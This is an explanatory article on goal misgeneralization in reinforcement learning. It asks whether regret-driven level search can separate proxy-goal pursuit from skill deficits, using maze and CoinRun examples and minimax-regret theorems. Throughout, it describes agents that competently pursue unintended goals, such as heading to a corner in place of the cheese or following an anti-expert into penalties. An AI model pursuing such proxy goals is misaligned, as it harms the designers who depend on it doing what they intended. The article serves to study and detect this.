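# Does regret-driven level search detect proxy goals or only skill deficits?

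## What are regret-driven level search and proxy goals?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make rewarded behaviour more frequent. The environment is usually a simulation with many possible settings. For example, the walls of a maze can be in different places, and the ground under a walking robot can be smooth or broken. In regret-driven level search, an algorithm chooses which settings the agent trains on. It searches for settings in which the agent scores far below what is achievable. This shortfall is called the agent's regret.

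Researchers developed the main methods between 2020 and 2022 to train agents that are more skilful and cope better with unfamiliar environments. A later idea is to use the same search against proxy goals. A proxy goal leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training environments, but to different behaviour in some others. An agent that has learned a proxy goal does well in training but may competently pursue the wrong goal in a new environment. A search for high-regret levels might reveal such an agent, but it might mainly return tasks that the agent is not yet skilled enough to do.

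### The mouse and the cheese

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a small environment that makes the problem easy to see in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A simulated mouse moves up, down, left or right through a 13 by 13 grid, where walls block some squares and one square holds cheese. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, the only reward available, and ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after 128 steps. The mouse's input covers the whole maze, including the cheese's position, so missing information can't explain why a mouse walks past the cheese.

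The designer wants the mouse to get the cheese, which is in the top-left corner in almost all the training mazes. "Go to the top-left corner" is a proxy for that goal because, in those mazes, a shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese. Rewards can distinguish between the two goals only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

A *level* is one fully specified environment. In the cheese maze, it is one arrangement of walls with one starting square for the mouse and one square for the cheese. The *level space* is the set of all levels that the search can produce. It depends on which features of the environment are parameters, so the search can move the cheese only if the cheese's position is a parameter. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each situation. The *designer's reward* is the reward function that the designer wrote down.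 It may differ from the intended goal, although the two agree in the cheese maze.

The *return* of a policy π in a level θ is the sum of rewards it can expect to collect there, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π, θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Because of the discount, cheese now is worth more than cheese later. If the shortest path to the cheese takes d steps, the best achievable return is γᵈ⁻¹. Regret is then a subtraction:

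Regret(π, θ) = V\*(θ) − V(π, θ)

where V\*(θ) is the highest return that any policy could get in that level.

For example, suppose γ is 0.99 and the cheese is 11 steps from the mouse, well away from the top-left corner. The best achievable return is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. A slower mouse that takes 21 steps gets about 0.818, so its regret is 0.086. A mouse that goes to the top-left corner and stays there gets nothing, so its regret is 0.904. If walls seal off the cheese, the best achievable return is zero, so every policy has zero regret.

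The minimax regret rule goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). It applies to choices under ignorance, where the chooser has no probabilities for the possible states of the world. The chooser finds the largest regret each option could bring in any state, then picks the option for which that regret is smallest. When the options are policies and the states are levels, the rule becomes a training objective called *minimax expected regret*, which is to make the agent's worst regret over the whole level space as small as possible.

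In the cheese maze, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the optimal return exactly. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), whose levels are traffic scenarios, notes that the optimal return for a level is rarely available in general, so practical methods rely on a *regret estimator*, a computable stand-in for regret. The methods below differ partly in which estimator they use.

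### From random levels to searched ones

The simplest way to vary an agent's training is *domain randomization*, which means drawing each level at random from a fixed distribution. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used it to train an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The detector then located real objects to within 1.5 cm. The researchers reasoned that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would be just one more variation for the network.

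For agents, the weakness of this approach is that the distribution doesn't change with the agent's performance. If one training maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner, the mouse meets such mazes at that rate throughout training, however badly it does in them. Jiang (2023) observes in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that as the space of possible designs grows, random sampling becomes less likely to hit the particular levels that would be useful for learning.

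One could instead reward a level-building program for making the agent fail. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) tried this as a baseline. This reward favors mazes whose goal is unreachable, which teach the agent nothing. Regret doesn't favor them, since a maze with sealed-off cheese has zero regret. The paper also relates the three approaches to decision theory. Domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all unknown states as equally likely. Rewarding failure corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which judges each choice only by its worst outcome. Minimax regret is Savage's alternative to both.

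The same paper introduced the term *unsupervised environment design* (UED). In UED, the designer supplies an environment with free parameters, and a *teacher*, the part of the algorithm that chooses or generates levels, keeps adapting those parameters to the current agent. Dennis and colleagues proposed a method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). It trains the teacher alongside two agents, the protagonist, which is the one the designer cares about, and the antagonist, whose returns are compared with the protagonist's.

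1. The teacher builds a level. In the maze experiments it placed the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. Protagonist and antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The algorithm takes the antagonist's best return and subtracts the protagonist's average return. The difference serves as the estimate of regret.
4. The teacher and the antagonist receive this difference as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and all three learn from the result.

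The teacher gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail in it, or for a maze that both agents solve equally well. It gets the most reward for the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, because when finishing sooner gives a higher reward, the antagonist scores higher in an easy level than in a hard one. Once the protagonist has learned that level, the teacher has to find a harder one, so a curriculum emerges without anyone designing it.

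Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its strategy alone, and if the teacher and the antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist. They also proved that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds in every level where success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and every outcome is clearly a success or a failure. The gap between successes and failures must also be wider than the spread within either group. Actual training may not reach the equilibrium, so neither result guarantees how a particular agent will behave.

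The agents were tested for transfer on human-designed mazes they had never seen. In the two hardest, Labyrinth and Maze, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials, respectively. Agents from the failure-seeking baseline reached it in 10% and 0%, and agents trained by domain randomization never reached it in either maze.

PAIRED's teacher is itself a learning program and is slow to train. *Prioritized level replay* does not use a learned teacher. The original version, from *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), revisits levels that the agent has already played, favouring those from which the agent seems to have most left to learn. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) connected this method to the theory behind PAIRED and introduced *robust prioritized level replay*. This algorithm keeps a limited store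 of levels, and at each step it randomly chooses between drawing a new random level and replaying a stored one. The agent plays a new level without learning from it, and the algorithm stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough. When the agent replays a stored level, it learns from it, and the algorithm then updates the regret estimate.

Jiang and colleagues call the ban on learning from fresh random levels counterintuitive, since the agent ends up training on less data. They argue that random levels mostly lack structure, and that training on them pushes the agent towards doing well in unstructured levels at the expense of robustness. Without updates on random levels, the minimax regret guarantee holds at equilibrium. The ban also improved results in experiments on mazes and on car-racing tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits.

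A maze with the cheese away from the corner may turn up once in a thousand draws. If the mouse ignores the cheese and the estimator detects the resulting loss, the algorithm stores the maze and gives it to the mouse repeatedly. The algorithm still has to wait for the first such maze to turn up, because it can only select levels, not create them.

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*. ACCEL keeps the store and the replay, but also edits levels. After the agent has trained on a stored level, the algorithm makes a few small random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and the algorithm adds the level to the store if its estimated regret is high. The method assumes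 that levels a few edits apart have similar regret, so one high-regret level can lead to many more. If the edits can move the cheese, they can also produce a kind of maze that the random generator never produced.

In the maze experiments, ACCEL started with empty rooms and gradually produced mazes with many more walls and longer solutions than those from the other methods. Its agents solved nearly all of the unseen test mazes, while agents trained with robust prioritized level replay, the next best method, solved less than 80%.

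These results all measure skill. The experiments tracked how complex the training levels became and how often agents reached the goal in harder, unfamiliar levels. Parker-Holder and colleagues aimed to train more generally capable agents, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had promoted UED as a way to learn from fewer samples and to generalize capabilities. Dennis and colleagues also hoped that automatically generated environments would reveal troublesome cases before a system met them in use, but their experiments did not distinguish failures caused by an agent's goals from failures caused by gaps in its ability.

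The emphasis has changed little since. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) still describe the purpose of UED as better generalization and performance in unseen environments, and they find that existing regret estimators miss challenging levels. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compares PAIRED, robust prioritized level replay, ACCEL and domain randomization on four-legged robots, so the early methods are still used as baselines. The idea has also spread beyond mazes and robots. *SPADE* (2026) uses a regret-like signal to steer the generation of executable software environments towards the limit of what an agent can do.

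### Wrong goals and missing skills

The cheese maze comes from a different line of research. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then placed the cheese at random. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. It did much the same when the cheese's position varied within a small region near that corner during training, so that the proxy no longer matched the reward perfectly. The mouse stopped relying on location only when the region was quite large.

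In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, an arcade game in which the agent runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end. When the experimenters moved it, the agent could still jump and dodge as well as before, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They therefore counted two kinds of failure separately. They recorded a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and *goal misgeneralization*, or *goal failure*, if it missed the coin but reached the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal failure. This is a strong reason to want a search that finds such levels, because a designer who does not suspect the proxy goal would have no reason to add them by hand.

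Their formal definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new environment and that its behaviour look goal-directed. For the second condition, they compare two explanations of the behaviour. One is a weighted mixture of agents that pursue various objectives, and the other is a weighted mixture of "devices", which are policies that optimize nothing. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if it is on average more probable under the first mixture. The result depends on the choice of objectives, devices and weights, so applying the definition takes some judgement.

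Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a stricter definition, which also requires the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new environment. As a provisional test, they call a model capable of a task if it would need only a little further tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Goal misgeneralization then means that the model has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one.

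One of their examples shows both kinds of failure, with a correct reward function throughout. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. In training, it was accompanied by an expert bot that visited them correctly, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it around every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, even though its input included past rewards.

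The two definitions classify some agents differently. A mouse might run expertly to the top-left corner of a maze but be unable to find its way to cheese in the middle even if it tried. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, it has misgeneralized its goal, because its behaviour is goal-directed and its reward is low. Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability. The mouse has both a proxy goal and a *skill deficit*, and correcting one would not correct the other. A skill deficit is a failure that occurs because the agent cannot do what the intended goal requires.

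The distinction is older than either paper. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace it to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 separated "benign" failures, in which an agent does not act capably in a new situation, from "malign" ones, in which it acts capably towards an unintended objective.

A capability failure is "benign" only by comparison, since a clumsy machine can still cause accidents. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal failures can do more damage, because an agent that capably pursues a wrong objective can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. The sphere experiment shows this on a small scale. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a total reward of 0 or 1, while skilfully following the anti-expert earned a heavily negative one.

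In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann consider an agent that plans ahead using two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of what is rewarding. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better world model can make goal failures worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong end. A developer who mistakes a goal failure for a capability failure may therefore choose a remedy that aggravates it.

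Regret-driven search doesn't show why an agent failed on a level. For example, it may return a maze with the cheese in the bottom-right corner and regret close to the maximum. The mouse might have gone straight to the top-left corner and stayed there, which would suggest a proxy goal, or it might have headed for the cheese and got lost, which would suggest a skill deficit. The mouse earns no reward in either case, so the regret is the same.

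## What does a high regret score say about why an agent failed?

The best achievable return in a level is the same for every agent, so an agent affects its regret there only through its own return. Two agents with equal returns in a level therefore have equal regret, however differently they behaved.

In the cheese maze, the return depends only on how likely the mouse is to reach the cheese and how many steps it takes. It leaves out the rest of the mouse's behaviour, including where the mouse goes when it doesn't reach the cheese and how directly it gets there.

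### Different failures with the same score

Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner, 40 steps from the mouse. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99, the best achievable return is 0.99³⁹, or about 0.676. A "lost mouse", which wants the cheese but can't find its way there before the episode ends, gets a return of 0, so its regret is about 0.676.

Now suppose the cheese is 40 steps away in another part of the maze, and a skilled mouse walks straight to the top-left corner and stays there. This corner mouse also gets no reward, so its regret is also 0.676. It failed because it has the wrong goal, whereas the lost mouse has the right goal but lacks a skill.

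Regret doesn't distinguish between partial failures either. If the cheese is 11 steps away, a mouse has a regret of about 0.452 if it always takes 80 steps to reach the cheese, if it takes the shortest path in half its attempts and gets lost in the rest, or if it heads for the cheese in half its attempts and for the corner in the rest.

A wrong goal may also merely delay the reward. Langosco and colleagues built a maze where a mouse collects keys and uses one to open each chest, with rewards only for opening chests. They trained the mouse with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best policy opens three chests at steps 10, 20 and 30. A mouse that first spends 30 steps gathering surplus keys opens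 each chest 30 steps late, and its regret is 0.647 out of a possible 2.487. A mouse whose only goal is to open chests, but which navigates badly and loses the first 30 steps, has exactly the same regret.

The size of the score is more informative where a wrong goal leads to penalties. In the sphere experiment of Shah and colleagues, for example, an agent that followed the anti-expert had higher regret than one that did nothing. Regret above that of an idle agent shows that the agent's actions did harm, but not that the agent was competent, because a clumsy agent can also run into penalties.

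### Failure on an easy level

The corner mouse's regret rises if the cheese is closer to it. With the cheese 5 steps away, but still outside the corner, the best achievable return is 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. The mouse still gets nothing, so its regret is 0.961 instead of 0.676, even though it behaves exactly as before.

No reward in the cheese maze is negative, so regret cannot exceed the best achievable return. At a discount factor of 0.99, regret can be above 0.9 only if the cheese is within 11 steps of the mouse. A mouse that fails to reach cheese this close is either very unskilled or not trying to reach it. If the mouse has already found its way through much longer mazes, a lack of skill is a less plausible explanation. High regret on an easy level therefore hints at a wrong goal, though this is an inference from the formula, not an experimental finding.

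Some invented failure rates show how strong the hint could be. Suppose a mouse that wants the cheese fails in 30% of mazes where the cheese is 40 steps away, but in only 1% where it is 5 steps away. The corner mouse fails in all of these mazes unless the cheese is in the corner or on the way to it. A failure in a randomly chosen 40-step maze then multiplies the odds that the mouse has the wrong goal by about 3, and a failure in a randomly chosen 5-step maze multiplies them by about 100.

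However, regret-driven search looks for the mazes where an agent fails. At a failure rate of 1%, even a mouse whose goal is the cheese will fail in about 100 out of 10,000 easy mazes, so the search should find a few such failures with any imperfect agent. A high failure rate across easy mazes that the search did not select would be much better evidence of a proxy goal.

PAIRED's teacher prefers easy levels that the protagonist fails, whether the protagonist lacks the skill or has the skill but the wrong goal. Dennis and colleagues interpret these failures as a sign of missing skill. They describe the levels as lying just outside the protagonist's skill range, in what educational psychologists call the "zone of proximal development". That interpretation is reasonable in the setting they were writing about, which was training a more capable agent.

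Even a short path can be hard for a particular agent. Langosco and colleagues consider a policy that has memorized a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal and behaves randomly everywhere else, so it gets stuck when the starting square changes. A mouse with this kind of policy could fail in a 5-step maze through lack of skill alone, even if it had performed perfectly in training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.999, which also makes the corner mouse's regret nearly insensitive to its distance from the cheese. Its regret is 0.962 when the cheese is 40 steps away and 0.996 when it is 5 steps away. A maze with regret above 0.9 can have a path of up to 106 steps, so anyone who wants to know whether it was easy has to measure the path.

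### Dividing regret into a goal gap and an execution gap

One might hope to get a diagnosis by dividing regret into two parts. Suppose a tester suspects a particular proxy goal, such as going to the corner. Let π\* be the best policy for the designer's reward in a level, and let π̃ be the best policy for the proxy goal. Then

Regret(π, θ) = [V(π\*, θ) − V(π̃, θ)] + [V(π̃, θ) − V(π, θ)]

where every V is a return under the designer's reward. The first bracket is the *goal gap*, the reward lost by pursuing the proxy perfectly. The second is the *execution gap*, the further reward the agent loses by doing worse than a perfect pursuer of the proxy. The equation always holds, because V(π̃, θ) cancels out. The division is a thought experiment, and the table applies it to mazes where the best path to the cheese is 40 steps long. The best proxy policy here goes to the corner and stays there.

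| Position of the cheese | Mouse | Regret | Goal gap | Execution gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | Lost mouse | 0.676 | 0 | 0.676 |
| Elsewhere | Corner mouse | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | Lost mouse | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | Slow mouse that reaches the cheese in 60 steps | 0.123 | 0.676 | −0.553 |

The division looks right for the lost mouse when the cheese is in the corner, and for the corner mouse when the cheese is elsewhere. But when the cheese is elsewhere, the division also assigns all of the lost mouse's regret to the goal gap, even though this mouse wants the cheese. The slow mouse gets the same goal gap, offset by a negative execution gap, because it does better than an agent that pursued the proxy perfectly.

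The goal gap does not depend on the agent's policy, π, so in a given level it is the same for every agent. It measures how much of the designer's reward would be lost by optimizing the proxy in that level. It can help find distinguishing levels, in which some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly under the designer's reward, but it cannot show that a given agent is pursuing the proxy.

The execution gap has a related flaw. It measures execution by the designer's reward, and reaching the corner earns no reward unless the cheese is there. A mouse that walks straight to an empty corner therefore has the same execution gap as one that gets lost on the way. Telling them apart requires scoring them on the proxy goal itself, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in a separate check.

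The proxy goal may also have several optimal policies that earn different amounts of the designer's reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the corner proxy as a reward of 1 for the first visit to the corner, so staying there afterwards and going on to the cheese are equally good under this proxy. Suppose the cheese is still 40 steps from the mouse by the direct route, and the corner is 10 steps from the mouse and 46 from the cheese. A policy that stays in the corner gives a goal gap of 0.676, while one that goes on to the cheese arrives after 56 steps and gives a goal gap of 0.100. The lost mouse's execution gap is then either 0 or about 0.575, depending on which policy the tester chose. If walls cut the mouse off from the corner, every policy is optimal for the proxy, and the goal gap can be anything from zero to the best achievable return.

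A tester could resolve the ambiguity by always using the proxy-optimal policy that does worst under the designer's reward. The definition of a distinguishing level is similar, since it requires only one bad proxy-optimal policy. The goal gap is then the most that perfect pursuit of the proxy could reduce the designer's reward, which may be far more than a particular agent's loss from pursuing it. The ambiguity disappears only in levels where every proxy-optimal policy is also optimal for the designer's reward, and the goal gap in those levels is always zero.

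The tester also has to name the proxy in advance, which can be difficult even after watching the agent. In CoinRun, where the coin was always next to the end wall during training, the agent's behaviour fitted both "move right" and "move to the wall". Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the end wall permeable. The agent passed through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, which supports "move right". But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. A goal gap calculated for the wall proxy would have measured a goal that the agent did not act on.

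Research on language models faces a similar difficulty. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their error into squared bias and variance. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. They interpret errors dominated by bias as consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and errors dominated by variance as incoherence. They found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

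The variance is useful evidence of how consistently an agent fails, but a consistent failure need not come from a goal. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* (2026), includes the objection that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a propensity. In reply, one of the paper's authors agreed that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent by their measure. Similarly, a lost mouse that always gets stuck in the same dead end shows no variance, and neither does the corner mouse.

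Hägele and colleagues suggest dividing bias further, into the model's average deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the designers intended. This distinguishes a badly written reward from the other causes. It does not distinguish between the two mice, because both deviate from a correct training objective.

Such divisions fail for a more general reason. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to infer what people want from what they do when they do not always act rationally. They represent a person as a reward function and a "planner", which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output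 the same policy whatever the reward function is.

By this standard, the corner mouse may want the corner and plan well, or want the cheese and plan badly in a particular way that leads it to the corner. It may even want to avoid the corner and always choose the worst action for that goal. Seeing the mouse in more mazes would not show which explanation is right, since the result holds even for an observer who knows the whole policy.

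Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd pairs of planner and reward function are among the simplest that fit the agent's behavior, such as a planner that ignores its reward function paired with a reward that is always zero. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives a pair about as simple as the original. These arguments are less rigorous than the one-line theorem because they depend on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity.

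Diagnosis is still possible despite the theorem, because the theorem allows every conceivable planner and a tester can reasonably rule most of them out. If a mouse takes short paths to the corner in hundreds of different mazes, the tester can sensibly assume that the corner is its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions of this kind, which observation alone cannot supply. But a tester who has only the regret score does not know where the mouse went, and so cannot apply such an assumption.

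### Impossible tasks

Within a single level, regret ranks agents in the reverse order of their returns, so it adds no information beyond the returns. It does add information when a search compares levels. A search for low returns would score three mazes equally, because the return is zero in each: one where the lost mouse fails to reach the cheese, one where the corner mouse ignores it, and one where walls seal it off. Regret is high in the first two mazes and zero in the third. High regret therefore rules out one explanation of failure, that the task was impossible.

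Dennis and colleagues tested this correction on a simulated hopping robot. An adversary applied extra forces to the robot's joints, and over the first 300 rounds of training the researchers raised the limit on these forces from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. An adversary that aimed only to lower the robot's reward then drove that reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary, which gains nothing when both agents fail, kept the task feasible.

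Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the same contrast in an environment with a known proxy goal. In robust prioritized level replay and two versions of ACCEL, they replaced the regret estimate with the negative of the agent's return, so the algorithms stored the levels with the lowest returns. For most training distributions in the cheese maze, around 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of mazes in the base distribution. The cheese is always in the corner in the base distribution, and randomly placed walls sometimes seal it off.

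The share of unsolvable mazes in the store fell to around 50% as the training distribution included more mazes with randomly placed cheese. The researchers suggest that unsolvable mazes were then slightly harder to find, since walls cut off a corner more easily than an interior square. Only about 7% of mazes with randomly placed cheese are unsolvable to begin with.

The resulting agents did badly even in mazes with the cheese in the corner, where the proxy and the intended goal agree. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the main reason is that the agents almost never received a reward in the stored levels, and so had nothing to learn from. The regret-based versions of the algorithms quickly removed mazes with unreachable cheese from their stored levels.

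The maximin objective would be a problem even with perfect training, because it selects the policy with the highest return in the worst level. If the level space contains a single unsolvable maze, the worst-case return is zero for every policy, so a mouse that always goes to the corner satisfies the objective as well as one that finds the cheese in every solvable maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a maximin policy need not do better in any level than the best achievable return in the worst levels, which leaves room for goal misgeneralization wherever higher returns are possible.

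A high regret score rules out only one explanation for failure, that no policy could do the task. If the agent cannot observe which level it is in, some of its regret may also come from missing information, and neither a better goal nor more skill would remove that part.

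## Does low worst-case regret rule out pursuit of a proxy goal?

A high regret score doesn't show why an agent failed. Low regret in every level of the level space is more informative. An agent has high regret in any level where it gives up a lot of reward to pursue a proxy goal, so low regret in every level means that it never does this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made this argument precise with two theorems, one about training for a high average return and one about training for low worst-case regret.

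### Levels that can expose a proxy

The theory assumes that the designer's reward correctly specifies the intended goal, and it represents the proxy goal with a second reward function. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy in that level is also optimal for the designer's reward. Training in such a level does not discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy.

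For a constant C of zero or more, a level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one proxy-optimal policy π̃ falls more than C short of the best achievable return under the designer's reward:

V(π̃, θ) < V\*(θ) − C

A maze is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in the top-left corner or sealed off. When the cheese is sealed off, every policy has zero regret. If the cheese is outside the corner and 5 steps away, the corner mouse loses 0.996 at a discount factor of 0.999. That maze is therefore C-distinguishing for any C below 0.996.

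Some levels are neither non-distinguishing nor C-distinguishing when C is above zero. For example, at a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that misses cheese 40 steps away has a regret of only 0.676. If C is 0.9, a maze with the cheese that far away and outside the corner belongs to neither class.

The theorems concern a change in how often C-distinguishing levels appear. These levels have a total probability of α in training and a higher probability, β, at deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent then rarely meets a C-distinguishing level until it is deployed.

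### A good average leaves room for the proxy

Standard reinforcement learning aims to maximize average return over a fixed training distribution. Since real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume training may end at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, they prove (Theorem 1) that if α is no larger than ε, at least one of the policies within ε of the best average is optimal for the proxy at deployment and falls more than βC short of the optimum under the designer's reward. The proof constructs one:

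1. In each C-distinguishing level, the policy copies a proxy-optimal policy that falls more than C short. The definition guarantees that there is one. In every other level, it copies any proxy-optimal policy. A single policy can do all this because the agent observes which level it is in.
2. In training, the policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels. It can lose at most 1 in each of the others, which have a total probability of α. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is no larger than ε, so training may end with this policy.
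3. At deployment, the policy loses more than C in levels with a total probability of β, so its average loss is more than βC.

Suppose α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, β is 1 and C is 0.9. Out of 10,000 training mazes, about 100 have reachable cheese away from the corner. The corner mouse loses at most 1 in each, or about 100 in total. The tolerance of 0.02 per maze allows a total loss of 200. At deployment, every maze is distinguishing, and the mouse's average loss is more than 0.9.

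The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. A mouse that finds the cheese everywhere is also within ε of the best average. Which of the two mice training produces depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of the theory.

Whether the theorem applies also depends on the size of the error, ε. If training found the exact optimum, ε would be zero, and the theorem would apply only if distinguishing levels never occurred in training.

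A larger α doesn't guarantee safety either. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but the same arithmetic applies. If α is 0.1 and ε is still 0.02, a mouse can ignore the cheese in a fifth of the distinguishing mazes and stay within the tolerance. If deployment consists only of the mazes where it ignores the cheese, it again loses more than 0.9 on average.

### Small worst-case regret excludes costly failures

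Under minimax expected regret, the teacher can respond to each policy with any distribution over the level space. The policy's worst-case regret is the largest average regret that the teacher can cause. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so this equals the policy's regret on its worst level.

Theorem 2 concerns the policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest that any policy achieves. Every one of them is within ε of the best possible average return at deployment. The proof has four steps:

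1. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Each level has an optimal policy, and an agent that observes the level can follow the right one each time. The combined policy has zero regret everywhere.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a worst-case regret of at most ε.
3. The deployment levels all belong to the level space, so the teacher could have chosen the deployment distribution. The policy's average regret on it is at most ε.
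4. Average regret on a distribution equals the shortfall from the best average return on it, because the combined policy from step 1 achieves the best return in every level at once. The shortfall at deployment is therefore at most ε.

With the same numbers as before, the corner mouse has a regret of more than 0.9 in every distinguishing maze, far above the tolerance of 0.02. It therefore fails the minimax criterion, and any policy that meets the criterion loses at most 0.02 at deployment. This holds even if α is zero, because the proof doesn't use the training distribution.

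An agent with low worst-case regret may still pursue the proxy where doing so loses little reward. At a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 20 steps reduces the return by slightly less than 0.02. A mouse that touched the corner on its way to the cheese whenever the detour was that short, and otherwise went straight to the cheese, would meet the criterion. So would a mouse that went to the cheese in 98% of its attempts and to the corner in the other 2%. Low worst-case regret limits the damage from a proxy goal, as measured by the designer's reward, but it doesn't show that the agent has no inclination towards the proxy.

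### The proof never uses the proxy goal

The statement of Theorem 2 includes a proxy goal, a training distribution and the constants α, β and C, but none of them appears in the proof. The proof shows that a policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε is within ε of optimal on every distribution over the level space. This rules out every large shortfall, whatever the cause, including those that come from pursuing a proxy goal.

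Low worst-case regret therefore rules out skill deficits too. Changing only the labels in Theorem 1 gives a counterpart for them. Suppose that 1% of training mazes are winding, with shortest paths of 60 to 90 steps, and that a mouse wants the cheese but always gets lost in those mazes. At a discount factor of 0.999, its regret in each of them is more than 0.9. The table compares this mouse with the corner mouse and with a mouse that always reaches the cheese but takes up to 20 more steps than necessary.

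| Mouse | Where it fails (1% of training) | Average loss in training | Worst-case regret | Within 0.02 of the best average? | Within 0.02 of the lowest worst-case regret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner mouse | Cheese outside the corner | At most 0.01 | Above 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Mouse that gets lost | Winding mazes | At most 0.01 | Above 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Slightly slow mouse | Nowhere | At most 0.02 | At most 0.02 | Yes | Yes |

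The first two mice get the same results despite having different faults. Training for average performance may produce either one, but training that came within 0.02 of the lowest worst-case regret would produce neither.

Other researchers have read guarantees of this kind as guarantees of skill. For example, Dennis and colleagues proved one such guarantee, and Mead and colleagues take it to mean that, when its conditions hold, an agent at equilibrium must be able to solve every solvable level.

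*SPADE* has a similar theorem for language-model agents. One model writes an environment and a hint, and its reward is the agent's return with the hint minus the agent's return without it. The theorem assumes that a hint always raises the agent's return to the best achievable without hints, and that the agent could learn to do equally well unaided. If any environment still had positive regret, the model writing the environments would gain by producing only that one, so at equilibrium the agent is optimal in every environment. Neither the theorem's statement nor its proof mentions a proxy goal.

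Because the proof does not mention the proxy, a single bound covers every proxy at once. A designer trying to prevent proxy goals therefore does not have to guess which one an agent might learn, whereas a tester must do so to calculate a goal gap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accordingly assume no prior knowledge of the proxy goal or of which levels are distinguishing.

If either a goal failure or a skill deficit lowers an agent's return by more than ε on some level, its worst-case regret exceeds ε. Worst-case regret of at most ε therefore rules out both kinds of failure at that size. A higher figure shows that the agent falls seriously short on at least one level, but not whether the cause is its goal or its skill.

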